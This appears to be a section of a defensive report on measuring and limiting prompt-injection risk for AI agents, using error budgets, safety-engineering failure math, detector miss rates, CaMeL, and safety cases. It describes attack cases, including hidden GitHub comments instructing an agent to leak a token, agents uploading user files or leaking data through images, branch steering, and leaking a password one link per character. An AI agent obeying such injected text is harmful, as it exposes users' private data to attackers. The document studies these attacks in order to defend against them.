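With two layers, the number of attacks that will succeed in a year depends on their joint miss rate, how many injections arrive, and how often the agent obeys them. The operator has to choose a limit on how many successful attacks are acceptable. Google's engineers set limits of this kind for outages and call them error budgets.

### Budgets for outages and for safety equipment

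A speaker in Datadog's talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* traces error budgets to Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google. He held that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost any service, because each step closer to it takes far more resources and benefits users less.

A team therefore sets a lower target and allows itself the difference. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, defines the budget as 1 minus the target. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down 0.1% of the time, which over 30 days is

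30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

A service that counts requests instead of minutes may fail 1,000 in every million.

Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the dispute behind error budgets, between developers who wanted to release quickly and reliability engineers who had reason to resist change. Both groups now agree on a quarterly budget, and a monitoring system measures how much of it the service has used. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop until reliability recovers. Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs from this freeze. It also requires a review of any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. Google Cloud (2018) describes the freeze as a last resort.

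An emergency shutdown system in a factory needs a different measure, because it may sit idle for years. The international standard IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety system fails when something calls on it. A detector's miss rate is a similar quantity, with each injection as a demand. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, relate this probability to the frequency of accidents:

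hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Engineers first choose a tolerable hazard rate, then calculate the failure probability they can accept. In the paper's example, a safety system opens a valve when pressure rises in a gas drum, and a mechanical device backs it up. The system can fail at most one time in 200 if it is needed twice a year, or one time in 2,000 if it is needed 20 times a year.

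### A budget for an agent service

The same reasoning gives a budget for completed attacks on an agent:

expected completed attacks = injected outputs × detector miss rate × share the agent obeys × gate miss rate

Each rate covers only the attacks that got past the previous step, so it may differ from the layer's rate on all attacks, as it did for LlamaFirewall. The formula also assumes that the agent never reads an output the detector has flagged and that every dangerous action reaches the gate, but neither is true of Claude Code's auto mode.

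Suppose an operator's agents read 20 million tool outputs a month, and its error budget is one completed attack a year. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Per month | Typical mix of attacks | Attackers who pick weak spots and retry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs | 20 million | 20 million |
| Injected outputs (1 in 100,000) | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by the detector | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
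| Obeyed by the agent | 1 (5%) | 24 (20%) |
| Allowed by the gate | 0.1 (10%) | 12 (50%) |

With the typical mix, 0.1 completed attacks a month is an average of 1.2 a year, just above the budget. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, the operator would have a 30% chance of none in a given year and a 34% chance of two or more.

In the right-hand column, attackers send the same number of injections but choose the category that the detector misses most, so that category's miss rate replaces the average. They also practise on their own copy of the agent until they find wording that it follows one time in five. When the gate blocks an action, the hijacked agent tries another way. If the gate had an independent 10% chance of missing each try, seven tries would get an action through 52% of the time, close to the 50% in the table. With the same detector, agent and gate, attackers complete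 12 attacks a month, or 144 a year. Sending more injections would raise the number further.

How good the combined rate is depends on the volume of injections. In the typical column, one injection in 2,000 succeeds, so a service that faces 2,400 injections a year would have 1.2 successes a year. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. For equipment that faces at most one demand a year, a failure probability of one in 2,000 falls in the second-strictest level. For systems as busy as this service, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and its most lenient level allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The service would exceed that limit by a factor of 14. The standard is for safety equipment, so an agent that only sorts mail does not need to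 meet it.

### Which inputs dominate

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any of them doubles the result. So the inputs that matter most are those whose true values could differ most from the operator's estimates. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the typical mix.

| Change | Completed attacks a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Agent obeys 20% of missed injections, not 5% | 0.4 |
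| Gate misses 50%, not 10% | 0.5 |
| Detector misses 60%, not 10% | 0.6 |
| 1 output in 1,000 is injected | 10 |
| 1 output in 3.3 million is injected | 0.003 |

Each layer changes the result by at most a factor of six, and the three together change it by a factor of 120. The two base rates at the bottom of the table, both plausible, differ by a factor of 3,300.

Researchers have begun to measure the base rate of injections on public sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known injection phrases. After the matches were checked, 9,676 pages were found to contain injections, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower bound, because the search could miss injections with unusual wording or in other languages, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login.

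Most of these injections would do little harm, though. Many were instructions to write nonsense or not to reuse the page's content. Of 15,387 confirmed injections, including some from two other sources, only 170 were attempts to run commands or extract secrets. Of the 12,075 injections in the archive, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, which some browsing tools never pass to the model.

The 1 in 3.3 million comes from GitHub, where software projects share code and discuss changes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments. It found hidden text addressed to AI agents in 16 items per million, but two-thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 items were attacks on someone else's agent. The search covered only text in hidden comments, so it would have missed an attack written in plain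 view.

An operator can't simply put either figure into the formula, because neither agents nor attackers choose pages at random. More than half of the 43 GitHub attacks targeted a project's own agents for sorting reports, reviewing code or running tests. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied how the project used it. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might expose it. A well-known agent that reads public submissions could face a much higher base rate than the GitHub average.

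The base rate also changes. Google searched several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were crude. If that growth continued for a year, the base rate and the expected number of completed attacks would both triple.

Khodayari and colleagues collected injections from real sites and had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%, and small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any of the attacks. Removing such comments is an easy way for an operator to reduce the number of injected outputs, at least until attackers move to visible text.

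### Separate budgets for irreversible harm

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, applies Google's idea to an agent's decisions:

budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

Policy breaches, cost overruns and actions based on invented facts all count against the same error budget. The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, and humans review more of its work as the budget runs down.

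With a 99.9% target, an agent that makes a million decisions a month is allowed 1,000 errors. Suppose it makes 200, of which 199 create duplicate calendar entries and one sends the customer database to a stranger. It has used only 20% of its error budget, so under the rule it would get more autonomy.

Google distinguishes between kinds of error in its guidance. A contacts application might fail to load profile pictures, or it might show a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the fault.

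An operator can set separate limits for reversible and irreversible harm. Suppose the operator in the example allows 12 reversible attacks a year but only one irreversible attack per century. If 5% of completed attacks are irreversible, the expected rates are 1.14 reversible attacks a year, about a tenth of the limit, and 0.06 irreversible attacks a year, six times the limit. Under a single limit of about 12 attacks a year, the expected total of 1.2 would give the operator no reason to act. With separate limits, the operator could require human approval only for irreversible actions.

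*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes an "autonomy budget" for coding agents that includes reversibility and blast radius (how much a failure could affect). The budget weighs a task's expected value against its cost, the human attention it needs and the expected loss from failure. Some security and policy limits apply regardless of expected value. A budget for irreversible harm would work best as this kind of limit, because otherwise a valuable enough task could justify any risk.

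Such a budget also has to cover all of an operator's agents together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company with a total exposure limit of $250,000. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. A gate that checked one order at a time approved every purchase, and the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. Each approval was correct under the gate's rules, so its miss rate would not have revealed the problem.

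Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's alternative charges each order to a shared account, based on a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery. It kept the company within its limit in all 300 simulated runs, but let through only 14% of the sudden burst of orders. The real loss can still exceed the budget if the estimates are wrong, either because someone mislabels a type of order or because one event makes many orders lose money together.

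An injection on a public page can affect many agents in the same way. The 200 injected outputs in the example might all come from one page that 200 agents read. If every agent and safeguard responded identically, the service would have a one in 2,000 chance each month of 200 completed attacks, and would otherwise have none. The expected number would still be 0.1 a month. That case is extreme, but injections on the web do repeat. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed.

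### Where the comparison with outages fails

A monitoring system can measure an outage because requests fail, but a successful injection may leave no error. The agent sends the email, the mail tool reports success, and the user gets the answer they asked for. An operator that counts only the attacks it knows about could have ten thefts in a year and still see an unused error budget.

Safety engineers have a similar problem. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, note that a dangerous failure in a rarely used system may stay hidden for some time. Engineers look for such failures with regular proof tests, which Intertek illustrates with the test button on a smoke alarm. If parts fail at a constant rate, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

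failure rate × time between tests / 2

The safety system for the gas drum has a failure rate of 4.1 per million hours. To keep its failure probability at one in 200, engineers would have to test it about every 2,400 hours, or 100 days.

This calculation works for parts that break at random times, because a successful test shows that they have not broken yet. But a detector's blind spots exist from the day an operator installs it, and catching one test attack reveals little about whether it will catch a different kind. IEC 61508 also treats hardware and software differently. Part 6 (IEC, 2010) gives methods for calculating the probability of hardware failure, but for software it gives examples of applying tables of safety measures.

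A release freeze is also less useful against attackers. Thurgood's policy attributes about 70% of outages to changes, so a freeze should prevent some outages, but injections keep arriving during it. Reducing what the agent may do without approval, as *The CASE Framework* proposes, would limit the damage more directly.

Attacks also differ from ordinary faults because attackers look for known gaps. In the example, exploiting those gaps raises the number of completed attacks 120-fold without any change to the service. An operator that set its error budget from last year's attacks could exceed it soon after someone published a way past the detector.

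A small budget gives no early warning either. Under Thurgood's 20% rule, a service with a budget of 1,000 errors would hold a review while it still had up to 800 left, but the first completed attack would use up a budget of one a year.

Operators also need to decide whose actions count against the budget. Thurgood's policy lets a team keep working on new features if penetration testers hired to attack its systems used up the budget. An operator can reasonably exclude its own test attacks too, but it has to count everyone else's.

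### Estimating the attacks nobody noticed

One way to estimate unseen attacks is to plant test attacks in the live service. A planted email might tell the agent to send a harmless code word to an address that the operator controls. The operator can then measure how many planted attacks succeed and how many of those its reviewers later find. If S planted attacks succeed and the reviewers find s of them, along with r real attacks, then

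estimated number of real attacks = r × S / s

Suppose reviewers find 20 of 50 successful planted attacks and four real ones. If real attacks are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 40% of them, so there were about ten and six went unseen. Software testers use the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Real attackers have more reason to hide their work, so the true number of attacks is probably higher.

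If the reviewers find no real attacks, the formula gives zero, but some may still have occurred. If reviewers have an independent 40% chance of finding each attack, they would miss all the attacks about 8% of the time when there are five (0.6⁵) and just under 5% of the time when there are six (0.6⁶). A review that finds none therefore gives an upper bound of five attacks at 95% confidence.

Planted attacks can also reveal a safeguard that has stopped working. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, reports that 67 of the team's checks had been running empty commands for months. The team now tests its safeguards by deliberately introducing violations.

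Audits of past sessions can find attacks that nobody thought to plant. But in the typical column, the detector misses 20 injections in 20 million outputs, so a random sample of 10,000 outputs would have about a 1% chance of including one. Auditors would do better to sample consequential actions, such as payments to new recipients. If there were 100,000 such actions in a month and a random check of 5,000 found one hijacked payment, the estimate would be 20 hijacked actions that month, with a 95% interval from about one to 111. The audit would indicate a problem but give only a rough estimate of its size.

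Searching old sessions for suspicious phrases is a poor way to find missed attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text from review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many of them ordinary English or discussions of security. When Anthropic compared permission modes, it audited only the sessions that a safeguard had flagged, which cannot reveal attacks that every safeguard missed.

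Incident reports from users and outside researchers provide another list of attacks. If the operator compares it with the list from its audits, the overlap gives an estimate of the total:

estimated total = attacks found by audits × attacks reported / attacks on both lists

Missed attacks can be estimated with a formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations, which multiplies the sizes of two lists and divides by the number of entries they share. If audits find 12 attacks, outsiders report 10, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The lists contain 18 different attacks, so an estimated 12 were missed by both. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but a conspicuous attack is more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

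### The testing that very low rates require

By the rule of three, 3,000 independent attacks without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million such attacks.

The operator in the example expects 2,400 injections a year, so a budget of one completed attack a year allows at most one in 2,400 to succeed. To show that the system meets this budget, testers would have to run 7,200 independent attacks on the whole system without one succeeding. If the budget were one irreversible attack a century, they would have to run 720,000.

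Anthropic's outside test of auto mode, with no successes in 720 attempts on each model, falls well short of this. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4%, which would allow about ten completed attacks a year at 2,400 injections a year. The more cautious bound of 1.9% would allow about 46.

Testing each layer separately doesn't avoid the problem. In the typical column, only 0.5% of injections get past the detector and persuade the agent, so it would take 20,000 injections to test the gate on 100 of the resulting actions. The operator could instead give the gate dangerous actions directly, but would have to assume that these actions resembled the ones a hijacked agent would attempt.

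Evidence from deployment also accumulates slowly. An operator would need three years without a completed attack to show that the rate is below one a year. If the operator notices only one completed attack in ten, it would need 30 years without noticing any.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) both argued that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates needed in software that lives depend on. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years.

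An agent's developer can run tests much faster, so 3 million attempts may be feasible. Finding enough independent attacks is harder. If two attacks that use the same technique have a correlation of 0.5, then even unlimited rewordings of that technique count as only two independent attacks. The developer would then need at least 1,500 techniques to support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%, and 1.5 million to support a claim that it is below one in a million.

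## How much of a safety claim a detector can carry

Testing can rarely show that injections almost never succeed, so developers have to decide how far a safety claim should depend on a detector. The software developer Simon Willison doesn't think a filter should be the main defence. Anthropic defends auto mode by comparing it with what users do without it. Meta and the designers of the CaMeL system want the main guarantee to come from limits on what an agent can reach or do.

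### Why 95% can be a failing grade

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that filter vendors tend to claim they catch "95% of attacks", but that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Willison later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and find it.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so a filter that caught 95% of attacks would be a poor substitute. Language models have no such fix, because they process instructions and data as one stream.

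Willison therefore recommends making the attack pointless. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. He thinks outside communication is generally the easiest to remove, and notes that vendors usually fixed reported attacks of this kind by blocking it.

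His argument is strongest against attackers who can search for a detector's weak spots. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections over six rounds, with no feedback except whether each attempt had worked. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28%. The argument is weaker for most injections on the open web, which are crude and may never have been tested against a detector. A filter that catches 95% of attacks may also be good enough where a missed attack does little harm.

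### What the comparison with users supports

Anthropic argues that many users would have less protection without auto mode. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active command-line users in June 2026 had set rules that let the agent run any shell command or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none.

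The comparison supports a claim about relative safety. Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands and the paid testers missed 86%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for the same number to get through. Anthropic says that users leave the agent running for longer in auto mode, and that business customers who adopt it submit about 25% more code changes, but that increase is far too small to cancel the benefit. But a reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous commands would let through less than half as many as auto mode.

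A relative claim doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. The study also didn't compare auto mode with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can use. Its dangerous commands didn't come from an attacker trying to get past the classifier. Willison describes a possible attack of this kind, in which the instructions for a third-party package tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The command would look like ordinary setup to a gate, and Willison isn't sure any version of auto mode could stop it.

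Anthropic's engineers agree with much of this. In their post on containing Claude, they advise developers to restrict the agent's environment first and steer the model's behaviour second, and they say auto mode is meant for cases where such restrictions aren't available. They differ from Willison mainly over those cases, where Anthropic makes the classifier the default and Willison would still rather limit the agent's access. Anthropic considers sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

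### Limits that work without recognising an attack

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

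Meta illustrates its Agents Rule of Two with an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to forward the inbox's contents to an attacker. The developer could block untrusted input by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove access to private data by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict outside communication, the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Any of these measures stops the attack whether or not a classifier recognises the spam.

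CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text but limits what that text can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which uses two language models. If a user asks the agent to send a named colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the first model reads only the request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has the second model summarise them and sends the summary to that colleague. The second model reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the second model may obey it in what it writes, but the program has no step that sends such an email.

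An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can also enforce policies, such as one that stops private data from going to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which of the planned steps the agent takes but can't add a new one. This follows from the design, so it holds however an attacker words the injection and however many times they try. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of five models using an extended version of CaMeL. If these attempts are treated as a sample of attacks, as they would be for a detector, they support only an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate for each model. Here the tests also serve as a check on the design, and the result is evidence that the program works as intended.

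Testing found a gap in CaMeL's original design. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data through the second and passed the summary to the third as part of an instruction. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so an injection hidden in the database added a step to the agent's plan, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. On a benchmark of similar multi-agent tasks, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of which used this route. The extended version closes the gap by passing data between agents through a channel that the receiving planner can't read.

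### What the limits cost

CaMeL has to plan before it reads anything, so it fails when a tool's output shows that an unplanned step is needed. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. Better planners seem to lose less, though each estimate could be off by several points because each model was tested on only 112 tasks.

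The performance loss is larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events it couldn't observe. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

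Detectors can also make agents less useful. When Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, even without attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two other systems that restrict actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most seven points. Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

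The trade-off is hardest to avoid when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in outside text. One task in the comparison, for example, asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. On tasks like this, the rewritten attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. Progent and another system, DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at 11% or below for every type of task. But for many of the open-ended tasks they allowed only tools that read information, which would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill on the list. A detector lets the agent attempt such tasks, but the agent may then also carry out an item that an attacker added.

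Limits can also make an agent more convenient to use. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets the agent write only inside its workspace and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask before taking actions that couldn't do much damage.

### Harm that remains inside the limits

An attacker may be able to choose among the actions that a plan allows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner included a step to find and click cookie notices in case a web page showed one. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice then led the agent to the attacker's site without adding any step to the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests a defence that restricts each branch in advance to certain web domains and tool settings. No steering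 attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on clean tasks. As with other defences tested by their own developers, other attackers may find routes that the test left out.

A limit can also allow more than its designers realised. Anthropic's Cowork product let its agent, Claude, connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter, working as designed, allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credentials.

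*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Without approval, the agent could email only the user's own inbox, but a message could include an image from an outside website, and opening the message would request that image and pass data to the attacker. Willison (2026) also reports a vulnerability in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which he had previously admired for its protection against such leaks.

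Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as false information in the agent's answer, or mistakes that no attacker caused. The exception for supervised agents is another weakness, because an agent with all three properties has little protection if people approve its drafts as readily as the paid testers approved dangerous commands. Meta hopes eventually to use oversight agents and LlamaFirewall for this approval. The guarantee would then depend on a classifier's miss rate again, and in Meta's test about 10% of successful attacks got past both of LlamaFirewall's layers.

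### One claim argued in two ways

Suppose a company has a research agent that reads public web pages and internal files, then writes reports for employees. The company wants to claim that a prompt injection in a web page will not cause the agent to send private data outside the company. To make a safety case for this claim, the company has to state what must be true for the claim to hold, give evidence for each condition, and say what would prove the claim wrong.

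A detector's miss rate can't show that an agent will not leak data, so a safety claim based on the detector has to be weaker, such as an average of no more than one leak in ten years. Suppose the agent opens two million pages a year and one in 124,000 contains an injection, the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in a web archive. The agent would read about 16 injected pages a year, so to meet the claim, at most 0.6% of injections could succeed (0.1 leaks a year/16). By the rule of three, about 480 independent attacks without a success would support that limit.

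| What must be true | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads about 16 injected pages a year | Audits of the pages it has read | A campaign aimed at this company |
| The detector reads every page in full | Logs, and tests with injections in images and late in long pages | A file type or part of a page that the detector skips |
| At most 0.6% of injections cause a leak | At least 480 independent attacks on the whole system, including adaptive ones, at the threshold in use | A new technique, or attackers who practise on their own copy |
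| The tested system is the one in use | New tests after each change to the model, detector or tools | An update without a new test |

This test is practical to run, but the claim depends heavily on the first row. If someone planted 1,000 pages for this agent to find, a 0.6% success rate would mean about six leaks, and attacks designed for the agent would probably succeed more often.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) offers a way to include an attacker's effort in the argument. Its attackers are people who want an AI assistant to help them cause harm. The assistant's developer measures how long they would have to spend looking for holes in the safeguards, then estimates how many would give up. The final figure is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without it.

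The company could likewise measure how many hours skilled testers need to make the agent leak data, and compare the added risk with the existing risk of theft by other means, such as phishing emails. But an attacker can reuse a successful injection. If it takes 40 hours to develop and works against 1,000 companies, the effort per victim is 2.4 minutes. A safety case that counted the full 40 hours for each victim would greatly overestimate how many attackers would give up.

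The other version relies on blocked network access, with the detector as a second layer. The company can't block the network the whole time, because the agent has to read web pages. Letting the agent open only links it has already found would not be enough. An attacker's page could offer 36 links, one for each letter and digit, and an injection could make the agent spell out a 12-character password by opening one link per character, in order.

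Meta suggests a one-way switch between configurations. The agent would start with web access but no private data. After it finished reading, the system would cut off the network for the rest of the session and then open the internal files. The text the agent had read might still contain an injection, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

| What must be true | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
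|---|---|---|
| The agent has no private data while it can use the web | Checks on the user's request, saved memory and starting files | An employee who includes a confidential detail in the request |
| After the switch, nothing leaves the agent's environment | A review of the network settings, and attempts to get data out by testers who control the agent | An approved service that accepts uploads, or a fault in custom software |
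| Opening the finished report doesn't send data | Tests of the program that displays it | An outside image, as in Copilot Cowork |
| Later changes keep the barrier in place | The same tests after each change | An exception that someone adds for a new tool |

Testers can check this version of the claim without a successful injection by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent and instructing it directly to leak data. The claim would hold even if the detector missed every attack, so none of the four rows contains a miss rate. The claim also no longer depends on how many injected pages the agent reads.

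The detector can still reduce the number of reports that contain an attacker's false information, alert the operator to a campaign, and stop some attacks if the barrier has an unknown hole. But the company shouldn't multiply the chance of a hole by the detector's miss rate and treat the result as a leak rate. If there is a 1% chance that the design has a hole, the barrier most likely works in every session. If the hole does exist, it is probably there in every session until someone finds it, and until then the company has only the detector and the model's own resistance.

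The barrier makes the agent less useful for some tasks. For example, an employee might want news about every company on a confidential list of possible acquisitions. The agent couldn't search the web after reading the list, and putting the names in the initial request would break the first condition. The company could have a person do those searches, or accept the weaker claim for that task alone.

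### What to report with a miss rate

Outsiders can check a claim based on a miss rate only if they know how the developer measured it. The table lists the minimum they need to know and applies that list to auto mode's 17% miss rate from March 2026.

| Item to report | Reason | Auto mode's 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Threat covered | A rate for mistakes is not a rate for injections | Overeager actions |
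| Unit counted | Rates per text, action, attempt and task have different denominators | Actions |
| Sample size and interval | A rate from a few cases may be far from the true one | 52 actions, no interval |
| Operating point | A stricter or looser threshold changes the miss rate | Both stages, 0.4% false alarms |
| Coverage | The system misses whatever bypasses the classifier | Not given |
| Rates by category | An attacker can choose the worst category | Not given |
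| Attempts allowed | More attempts give an attacker more chances | One verdict per action |
| Static or adaptive attacks | Fixed attacks can understate the risk | No attacker involved |
| Conditional rates | Two layers may miss the same attacks | Can be calculated for the two stages |
| Model version and date | An update can change the rate | Sonnet 4.6, March 2026 |

Anthropic published most of the information in the column. The gaps are in coverage and categories, which account for much of the difference between its figure and later ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a zero well, giving the number of attempts and a Wilson interval for each model. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn that this may be due to the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger adaptive attacks might still work.

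Publishing miss rates by category could point attackers to a weakness that nobody outside the company has found. To reduce that risk, a developer could give the full table to customers and outside auditors, and publish the worst category's miss rate without naming the category. Secrecy protects very little when anyone can download the detector, because attackers can test it themselves.

NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, can influence such reports but are not regulators, so their advice binds a developer only where a law or contract adopts it. CAISI's work on testing agents for hijacking supports reporting rates by category and the use of adaptive attacks, two of the items in the table. NIST's draft taxonomy could help developers describe a third item, the threat covered, in shared terms.
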